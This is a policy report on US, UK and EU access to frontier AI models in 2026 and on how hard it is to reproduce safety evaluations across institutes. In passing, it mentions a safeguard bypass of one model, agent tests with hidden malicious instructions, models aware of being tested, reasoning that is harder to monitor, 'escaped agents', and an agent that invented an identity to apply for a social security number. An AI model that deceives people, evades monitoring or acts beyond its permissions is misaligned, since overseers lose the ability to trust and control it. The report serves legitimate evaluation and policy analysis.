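Britain has been more cautious about binding commitments. As of 22 September 2026, it had not signed a Finland-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory measures before a model's release (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). The Paris Call contains no such requirement, so it was easier for a government that opposes compulsory testing to sign.

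Burnham wants to continue this work through the G20, a group of large economies that includes all three governments. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to agree a single set of global principles and standards for AI. Stan notes that hours before Burnham announced the plan at the UN General Assembly, President Trump told the assembly that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI.

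## Who was refused American models in 2026, and why?

None of those agreements guaranteed anyone outside the United States access to an American model, and at times in 2026 several foreign users and testers lacked access to one. The table lists four episodes, the last of which reversed the third.

| Episode | Access at stake | Who decided | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | User access for all foreign nationals | US Commerce Department | Export-control letter | Controls lifted on 30 June |
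| June to September: Mythos 5 for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | User access for cyber defence | Anthropic, in talks with the European Commission | Voluntary agreement | ENISA was testing the model by 10 September |
| September: new models for AISI | Testing access | White House cyber office, by request | None cited | Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 |
| October: reversal for AISI | Testing access | Trump administration, according to the Telegraph | None cited | AISI tested an unreleased OpenAI model in November |

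### The June order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block dangerous requests, including many about hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest hacking models to repair their own systems.

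Three days later, at 5:21pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, and some Glasswing members kept access to the older Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

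The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read code and fix the flaws in it, and had turned up only minor vulnerabilities.

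Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model in the comparison could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the ban denied attackers very little. But Anthropic wanted the ban lifted, and its comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. The same technique might have worked on harder targets.

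Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That finding seems unlikely to have supported a ban, but Anthropic doesn't say whether CAISI reached it before or after 12 June.

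AISI had also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but British customers still lost access to the model along with everyone else. Read literally, the order also barred AISI's staff from using it, except US citizens and permanent residents.

### How using a model can count as an export

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technical information that leave the United States. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*,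 describes the June order as the first export control to target specific AI models.

US export rules can apply to people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". For example, if a Canadian engineer in San Francisco without permanent residency opened the files containing a controlled model's weights, the company would legally have exported technology to Canada.

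Ordinary customers send a prompt over the internet and get an answer back, but never see the weights. Lawyers disagree about whether this releases anything the regulations control. The government could be trying to control the weights, the answers or the use of the model itself.

The rules fit the weights best, because anyone who has the weights has the model. But the weights stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would affect only the staff who handle them. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

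Controlling the models' answers would be more ambitious. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. The user plainly receives the answer, so a release would clearly have taken place. However, the Commerce Department's letter named the two models but no category of answer. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, adds that the answers did not yet exist when the government restricted them, and BIS has previously said that potential access to technology is not a release.

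BIS's own advisory opinions weigh against the remaining possibility, that use of the model is itself an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that those opinions were still on BIS's website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have that power.

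The government's best reply may be that users can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This gives them some of the model's ability without seeing its weights. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't turn use of a model into a controlled release.

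The order's breadth is a separate problem. The Commerce Department relied partly on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, and partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner in the world, including ordinary civilians in Britain.

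Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, which draws on the letter's text, calls the legal backing novel and uncertain. The later judgement is better founded because the letter shows that the Commerce Department chose the broadest and least tested of the three targets.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, partly on the ground that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on that question.

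Customers would find it hard to obey another such order even if Anthropic could sort its own users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that companies often build a model into their own software, which sends it requests automatically. A bank in New York might have to find every program that called the model and work out which foreign employees or contractors could trigger those calls.

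### How access resumed

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, eased the order on 26 June by exempting a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions. The exemption also applied to foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. A French engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5, while a company in France could not.

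On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. It came back with a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Mythos 5 remained restricted to American organisations. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to bring in other domestic and international partners. The export controls had ended by then, so the continued restriction seems to have been based on an understanding between the company and the administration. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the American approach as "volatile".

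By the end of the dispute, the US government had gained more testing access. Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised computing power for government tests and staff to work alongside the evaluators.

Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the June executive order. He also said the Commerce Department's letter, which cut off users in allied countries, had not needed sign-off from State, Defense and Energy, the departments that review ordinary licence applications.

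### ENISA's wait for Mythos 5

ENISA helps EU countries defend their computer networks but does not enforce the AI Act. European politicians began pressing for the agency to get access to Mythos soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, calling for access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

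Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. The Commission did not confirm until 10 September that the agency had Mythos 5 and was testing it. The first partners had received the model three months earlier.

ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. That probably means looking for flaws in European systems so that their owners can repair them. The agency has access mainly as a user, although it will also learn something about what the model can do. How much it learns depends on which safeguards are active, and The Next Web reports that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed how the model is configured. ENISA did not receive the newer version,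 Mythos 5.1.

The US government caused only part of the delay. The export controls were in force for 18 of the roughly 100 days between Anthropic's offer and the Commission's confirmation. They may have delayed access for longer than that, since Anthropic was still clearing foreign partners with the government in July. There was also work to do in Europe. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the talks concerned arrangements for "secure access" on the European side.

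OpenAI moved much faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI had already given the agency an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). OpenAI and ENISA had presumably agreed most of the security terms by then. Astra was also a general release, while Anthropic has never offered Mythos 5 to the public.

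The Commission's statement named only ENISA, so it is unclear whether the AI Office also had access to Mythos 5. ENISA obtained the model by negotiation, although The Next Web treats its access as an early example of the AI Act being applied. The Act gives the power to examine models to the Commission, under Article 92 and not Article 55 as The Next Web reports.

Unlike the Commission, ENISA cannot order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Next Web says it is unclear what would happen if ENISA found something alarming. Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" from August, Pisonero Hernández reports, but the AI Office's first requests were only for information.

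The European Commission has begun to prepare for the next such model. In July, its *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a "blueprint for structured access" to guide European organisations that want to use advanced models for cybersecurity. The plan also includes a secure testing platform, which Techzine says is due by the end of 2026, and an EU evaluation capacity to support the AI Office from 2027. The blueprint could make access quicker to arrange, but it is only guidance and could not oblige an American developer to grant access.

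### The September request

AISI also lacked Mythos 5.1 when ENISA received the older version, according to an insider cited by Techzine. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test the new models, its second such setback that month.

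Politico reported the reason on 24 September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request covered only access for testing.

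A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

The security argument has some merit, because a tester with a powerful hacking model may learn of flaws in widely used software before American organisations have fixed them. The argument is weaker for AISI than for foreign users in general, because AISI exists to find such dangers.

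The claim about long-standing policy is harder to accept. AISI received Mythos Preview in April, and both AISI and the US government tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch. American officials may have seen each model slightly earlier, but in its account of those weeks Anthropic does not mention a rule that Britain had to wait.

The official cited no law, and a request creates no legal duty, but Anthropic appears to have complied. It had good reason to after the June order and Kessler's warning. Conner also raises the possibility that the unpublished framework restricts sharing with foreign governments.

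Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1. AISI could still test the public versions of Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, but Mythos 5.1 was not on public sale.

### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times. The account presents the change as part of a wider softening, since Trump's new AI task force had said two days earlier that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The two changes may have different causes. Butcher calls the reversal "a big win for the UK".

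The best evidence that access resumed is that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before its launch. OpenAI supplied the model without cyber safeguards, so the company had not reduced what it was willing to show.

That test doesn't prove that the administration abandoned its policy. In September it had asked developers to wait for an American review, and OpenAI could have done so and still given AISI the model in time for the November test. Proof would require evidence that AISI saw a model no later than the US government did. It is also unclear whether Anthropic has since given AISI Mythos 5.1.

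### What the episodes have in common

In each case, Americans decided who could have the model. Britain had a close working relationship with the developers and the EU had a law, but both had to negotiate or lobby for access. The official reasons all concerned hacking, and none of the officials quoted gave British or European AI rules as a reason for withholding a model. This is relevant to the debate over whether new legislation would make either of them lose access.

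The June order and the September request lasted about equally long. The government lifted the order after 18 days, and the Telegraph reported the end of the request 17 days after Politico revealed it. But the order had a text that lawyers could criticise and a customer could challenge in court, while AISI had nothing comparable to challenge. Without Politico's report, the public might not have known about the request.

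The pressure to end the June order and the September request also differed. By Anthropic's count, the June order took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, many of them American, and a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole US industry. The September request affected one foreign institute and cost the developers no sales, so British ministers had to make most of the case for lifting it.

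Of the bodies that wanted a model, only ENISA could have shortened its own wait. It could not have prevented the export controls, but having a secure place to run Mythos 5 would have left one less issue to negotiate.

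## Would the same model get the same result from each tester?

Two competent testers can easily get different results from the same model. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose public tests that the model already did well on, because the aim was to compare the institutes' methods.

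On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the three scores differed by more than 5 percentage points. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight. When they compared code and transcripts, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their software extracted the final answer in different ways. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

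The same institutes also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The British team scored the model at 73.3, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the American team at 82.7. No team had made a mistake this time, but the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving its instructions, while the other two had kept their instructions basic. The American score is a better measure of what the model can do, though the British score is a better guide to what a casual user would get.

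### Attempts and chance

The number of attempts a tester allows can greatly change the result. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A tester who allows one attempt will probably see it fail, while a tester who allows ten has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of seeing at least one success. The second figure would be more relevant if a real attacker could keep trying without being caught. But 40% would be too high if the attempts tended to fail for the same reason, because repeating them would then help less.

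Testers who do everything the same way can also get different scores by chance. In another illustration with invented numbers, one tester sees a model succeed at 12 of 40 tasks (30%) and another sees 18 of 40 (45%). The 95% interval for this 15-point gap runs from about −6 to +36 points. Because the interval includes zero, the results neither establish nor rule out a real difference. At the same success rates, each tester would need about 80 tasks for the interval to just exclude zero. If both had used the same 40 tasks, they could learn more by comparing the results task by task.

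### Budgets, tasks and versions

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how models' results change with their computing budget. In AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens to use, and some tasks took up to 50 million. AISI also estimates models' 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million.

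Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones, so a low limit also understates progress between models. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. But the effect depends on the subject, and on HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

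*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting results across a range of compute budgets and controlling for the budget when comparing generations of models. Two institutes that did this could compare their results at the budgets both had tested, even if one had far more compute than the other.

The choice of tasks also limits what a test can measure. The longest task in AISI's narrow cyber suite would take a person 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at the longest tasks almost every time, so AISI could give only a very uncertain upper estimate of the models' time horizons. A tester with longer tasks might find a large difference between two models that looked close to perfect on this suite.

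Testers may think they have the same model when they don't. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the first guidance from the international network under its new name, warns that companies can host the same model in ways that materially change its abilities. For example, a host might store the weights less precisely to save memory, or limit how much text the model can handle. The network advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is a good way to catch faults, but a tester who investigates only those differences could miss an error that happens to produce a score close to the developer's.

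Results can also differ because each tester's set-up gives a model different signs that it is being tested. The network asks testers to report any awareness of being tested that the model expresses, but two institutes would have no reliable way to find out whether unspoken awareness explained a difference in their results.

### The language exercise

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's second joint exercise, which tested the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The listed participants are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, but not the United States.

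The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on slightly different computing set-ups. Of the two models, which the report does not name, one gave an acceptable answer 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

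Another AI model graded the answers, and people then graded them independently. The AI and human grades differed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Often the tested model began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning. The disagreement rate in Japanese was larger than the 11-point gap between the two models' averages, though some of those disagreements would cancel out in the total.

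Human graders in different countries could correctly reach different verdicts on the same answer to one intellectual property prompt, which involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so in Canada the request no longer tested whether the model would help someone break the law.

### The agent exercise

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested models as agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the same nine participants as the language exercise, again without the United States. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the part on cyber.

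In the tests for fraud and leaks, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the agent could carelessly expose private information. Model A, a large closed model, behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B, a smaller open model, averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%.

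The two AI graders did worse than in the language exercise. One grader's verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. People also had trouble agreeing on what was safe, such as whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Even Model A's pass rate in English varies within the report, at 57.1% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's, possibly because the teams treated unclassifiable results differently.

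Limited skill sometimes kept agents from doing more harm. In Farsi, they often started a harmful task but could not use the translated tools well enough to finish it, which still counted as a failure. The Canadian team expects such models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. Some agents seemed to detect that the setting was artificial. When asked, one invented an identity and applied for a US social security number, then described its work as an exercise with a fictional character.

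The Singaporean and South Korean AI safety institutes later ran a joint test of how agents handle sensitive data in routine work, with no attacker involved (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026).

In the cyber part, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them. They gave two open models, E and F, tasks from two public collections, Intercode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 harder tasks). Each model normally had ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The teams then changed one setting at a time.

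The choice of collection made the largest difference. In one set of baseline runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode tasks and 10.5% of the Cybench tasks, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. A tester who used only Intercode would have thought both models fairly good at hacking, while one who used only Cybench would have thought them poor at it.

Most other changes had little effect. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference in the main analysis. But without its Python tool, Model E used 13 times as many tokens on Intercode, so removing the tool might have mattered more under a tighter token limit. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced Model E's success but barely affected Model F's. The teams think other settings had already limited how varied Model F's output could be.

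Repeated attempts mattered because a model could solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another. Over ten attempts, Model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model E on 39. The uncertainty in the overall success rate stopped falling after about five attempts.

Doubling the budget to 5 million tokens also produced almost no extra successes. On Cybench, Model E often spent its whole budget repeating plans that had already failed, while Model F tended to give up early. AISI's seemingly conflicting finding about larger budgets came from newer models, which can put more tokens to good use. If the institutes had used the 2025 result to set a common limit of 2.5 million tokens, it would have been far too low for the models that AISI tested a year later.

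Faults in the tests caused some failures. A keyword search found signs of problems such as missing files or unavailable services in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One Intercode task gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. The models could still have solved many of the affected tasks another way, so these percentages don't measure how many successes the faults prevented.

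### What each government asks a test to show

The EU, the US and Britain use tests for different purposes, which would produce different conclusions even if their methods were the same.

| | Risks covered | What the test should show | Can outsiders check the method? | Who sets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | What the model can do with state-of-the-art elicitation | Partly | The developer, supervised by the AI Office |
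| US classified benchmark | Advanced cyber capabilities | Whether a model counts as a covered frontier model | No | The NSA's director |
| AISI's published methods | Several, including cyber | How capable the model is, often at several budgets | Partly | AISI sets no legal limit |

The Code is the broadest of the three sets of requirements because it covers four risks, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) summarises. Developers must measure what the model can do and also look for ways each risk could arise in the real world. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), elicitation should match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects customers to use it. A test that gives the model no tools would not be enough if criminals could easily connect some.

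The Code also requires evidence that a test measures what it is supposed to, that the result holds outside the test, and that someone else could reproduce it. The network's exercises show that reproducing a result is hard, since three governments had to debug even GSM8K. But the Code lets each developer choose the tasks and budgets, so two companies could meet the reproducibility requirement with tests that nobody could compare.

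Outsiders cannot reproduce the American benchmark because it is secret. Besides protecting national security, the secrecy prevents developers from training models on the questions. But a British official who disagreed with an American result would not know whether to blame the tasks, the number of attempts or the budget.

The US could publish some of those details without revealing the questions. Canada's institute has proposed a similar compromise for evaluators generally, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators would explain their aims and methods but withhold dangerous data and details of successful jailbreaks.

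AISI publishes more about its methods, including *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", below which a failure would reveal little about the model. Such a minimum would be particularly useful to the other two governments, because they could apply it to their own tests without adopting AISI's tasks.

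### A shared method does not settle how much risk is acceptable

Two jurisdictions can use the same test method but set different thresholds for an unacceptable result. Police in Utah and Nevada can use the same breathalyser, but a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.06% is over the general legal limit in Utah and under it in Nevada. Similarly, AISI and the AI Office could agree that a model breaks into a simulated network in 40% of attempts, and their governments could still disagree about whether to allow its sale. One government might have better-defended hospitals or expect greater benefits from the model.

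More accurate measurement cannot settle that kind of disagreement. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, gives an example from GPT-6 Astra's safety report. OpenAI found that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released it anyway because it was relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment. An institute could confirm every measurement in the report and still think the release was too risky.

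The distinction is clearest in tests of capabilities. Whether a model obtained a hidden piece of text is a question of fact, whatever a government thinks of hacking. But the score on a test of safe behaviour already depends on a judgement about acceptable conduct, as the examples of the doctor and the Eliot poem show. Governments that wanted comparable results on such tests would first have to agree on some of those judgements.

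A threshold also makes small differences between testers matter more. Suppose two governments agreed to restrict any model that succeeded at 40% of tasks or more. In the example with 40 tasks, the tester who saw 12 successes (30%) would clear the model and the one who saw 18 (45%) would restrict it, although chance could explain the difference. The governments would need a rule for results close to the threshold, such as requiring more tasks or assuming the higher figure.

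### Standards and shared tools

Several organisations are working on common methods, but most of the formal standards do not cover the tests that governments run on frontier models.

| Work | Status | Does it apply to frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's benchmark guidance, AI 800-2 | Draft released for comment by February 2026; the network still cited the initial draft in July | Yes, as voluntary guidance |
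| The network's best practice | Completed in July 2026 | Yes, but it excludes most tests of agents |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | First AI Act draft opened for public comment in October 2025; main standards planned for the end of 2026 | Not directly; its main task is high-risk systems |
| ISO/IEC standards | Management standard published in 2023; some testing standards still in development in 2025 | Partly; mainly covers how organisations manage AI |
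| Inspect | Available and in use | Yes |

CAISI prepared NIST's draft, which covers automated benchmarks, tests that software or another AI model can grade. The United States has continued to help develop methods, although it was absent from the two later exercises. CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss best practices (CAISI, 2026). The cyber part of the agent exercise used CAISI's version of Cybench. AISI and CAISI have also written a joint paper on analysing test logs.

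The network's own guidance builds on NIST's draft and tells testers to record the model version, the host, the number of attempts, the settings and whether safeguards were on. It also warns against improving the instructions on the questions used for the final score, because the instructions may then suit those questions unusually well. As a starting point, it suggests tuning the instructions on 70% to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest for the final test.

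That advice is hard to follow with a small test. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the final test would contain only 8 to 12. A score near 50% on so few tasks would have a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb. Testers would often do better to tune on one collection of tasks and measure on another.

The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it sets no thresholds. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person, and the special problems of testing agents. It therefore largely does not cover AISI's simulated networks. The network behind the guidance plans to work on agents next, which would make the guidance much more relevant to the results that worry governments most.

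JTC 21 is a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, on subjects such as risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. The standards were due in 2025, and their delay was one reason the EU postponed those rules. A hospital or bank that builds a high-risk system on a frontier model may use these standards, but they do not specify how to test the model itself for dangerous hacking skills. The model's developer can use the Code of Practice for that.

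The two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, publish AI standards jointly. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets them. Certification shows that the company has procedures for dealing with risk, but doesn't mean a model passed a particular test. The ISO/IEC 42119 series deals with testing more directly and includes planned work on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

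Inspect is the closest thing to a shared testing tool that governments already use. AISI released it as open-source software, so anyone can use or change it for free. It sends tasks to a model, runs the tools the model calls, grades the answers and keeps a log. In the agent exercise, it gave AISI, the AI Office and Australia a common format for messages and tool calls. NAAIMES recommends either Inspect or Moonshot, an open-source tool from Singapore, because testers who write their own software are more likely to introduce errors.

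Institutes using the same software can still get different results, because each chooses its own budget, instructions and tasks. Shared software makes those choices easier to find in the logs, but it can also spread mistakes. Every institute that ran the faulty Intercode task would have sent its model looking for the same misnamed file, and three matching scores would have looked like confirmation of the result.

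## Which legal and political differences stand in the way?

Even if the UK, US and EU tested a model in the same way, they could not always share the results with one another or act on them. Laws on evidence and secrets create some of the obstacles. Others come from trade disputes and policy changes that have little to do with AI testing.

### Voluntary findings as evidence

If AISI tested a model with the developer's permission and sent the European Commission a report that the model can break into well-defended networks, the Commission could probably use that report in a case against the developer. The Commission's July 2026 regulation on proceedings does not exclude voluntary evidence, and anyone who supplies documents voluntarily accepts that the accused company may get access to them.

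Under the European Commission's rules, a company that has received the Commission's preliminary findings can obtain every document they mention, with confidential passages blacked out. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, but they may not share its contents with the company. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would do too much harm to whoever supplied it.

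AISI might therefore hesitate to send more than a summary. Then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), it said it kept details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It publishes more now, but it would still not want experts hired by a developer to read its unpublished tasks.

The report might also make poor evidence. The same 2024 statement says that AISI gives feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy" and does not aim to certify any system as safe. A developer facing a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover would surely quote this in its defence. The Commission would do better to treat the report as a reason to run its own evaluation under Article 92 and rely on those results.

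Developers may also withhold information from an institute that shares it too widely, as Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. An institute without legal powers can't force them to hand it over, and may not know what to ask for. She proposes that the British and American institutes share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an incident by default. They would decide case by case whether to share results after a model's release, and would share earlier results only with specific trusted allies, if at all.

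Recent experience gives this fear some support. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their escaped agents, and the Office responded by sending formal requests and, reportedly, preparing a case. A company's lawyers could conclude that volunteering the documents had gained it nothing. OpenAI still gave AISI an unreleased model in November. A fine based on one of AISI's findings would be a stronger test of companies' willingness to cooperate, but the Commission is not known to have imposed one.

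Legislators could make disclosure less risky for companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes safe harbours that can reduce or waive the penalty for a company that finds its own violation through systematic audits, reports it promptly and corrects it. Serious and bad-faith cases would not qualify. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests binding restrictions that allow recipients to use shared information only to reduce risks.

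*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that no voluntary system is likely to make developers share near misses that could hurt their reputation, so governments will have to require some disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting could be mandatory for developers and voluntary for the people and companies using their models.

### Could the EU receive classified American results?

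The United States could choose to send assessments of models to foreign governments. Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, does not mention foreign governments when it deals with sharing these assessments, so it neither provides for sending them abroad nor forbids it.

The EU and the United States already have a legal channel for sharing classified information. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision 2007/274/JHA* (2007) approved an agreement between them on protecting such information, and the agreement covers the European Commission. It governs how each side must handle the other's classified information but does not oblige either to provide any.

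Before classified material is shared, security officials on both sides must agree that the recipient can protect it. Anyone who reads material marked Confidential or above needs a security clearance and official duties that require access. Contractors also need US consent, which could slow the EU's AI Office, which plans to hire outside experts for its evaluations.

The limits on use matter more. The Commission could use the information only for the purpose the United States had provided it for, and could not pass it on without written approval. If the NSA warned the Commission about a model so that European power companies could repair their systems, the Commission's AI Office could not use that warning to bring a case against the developer unless the United States agreed.

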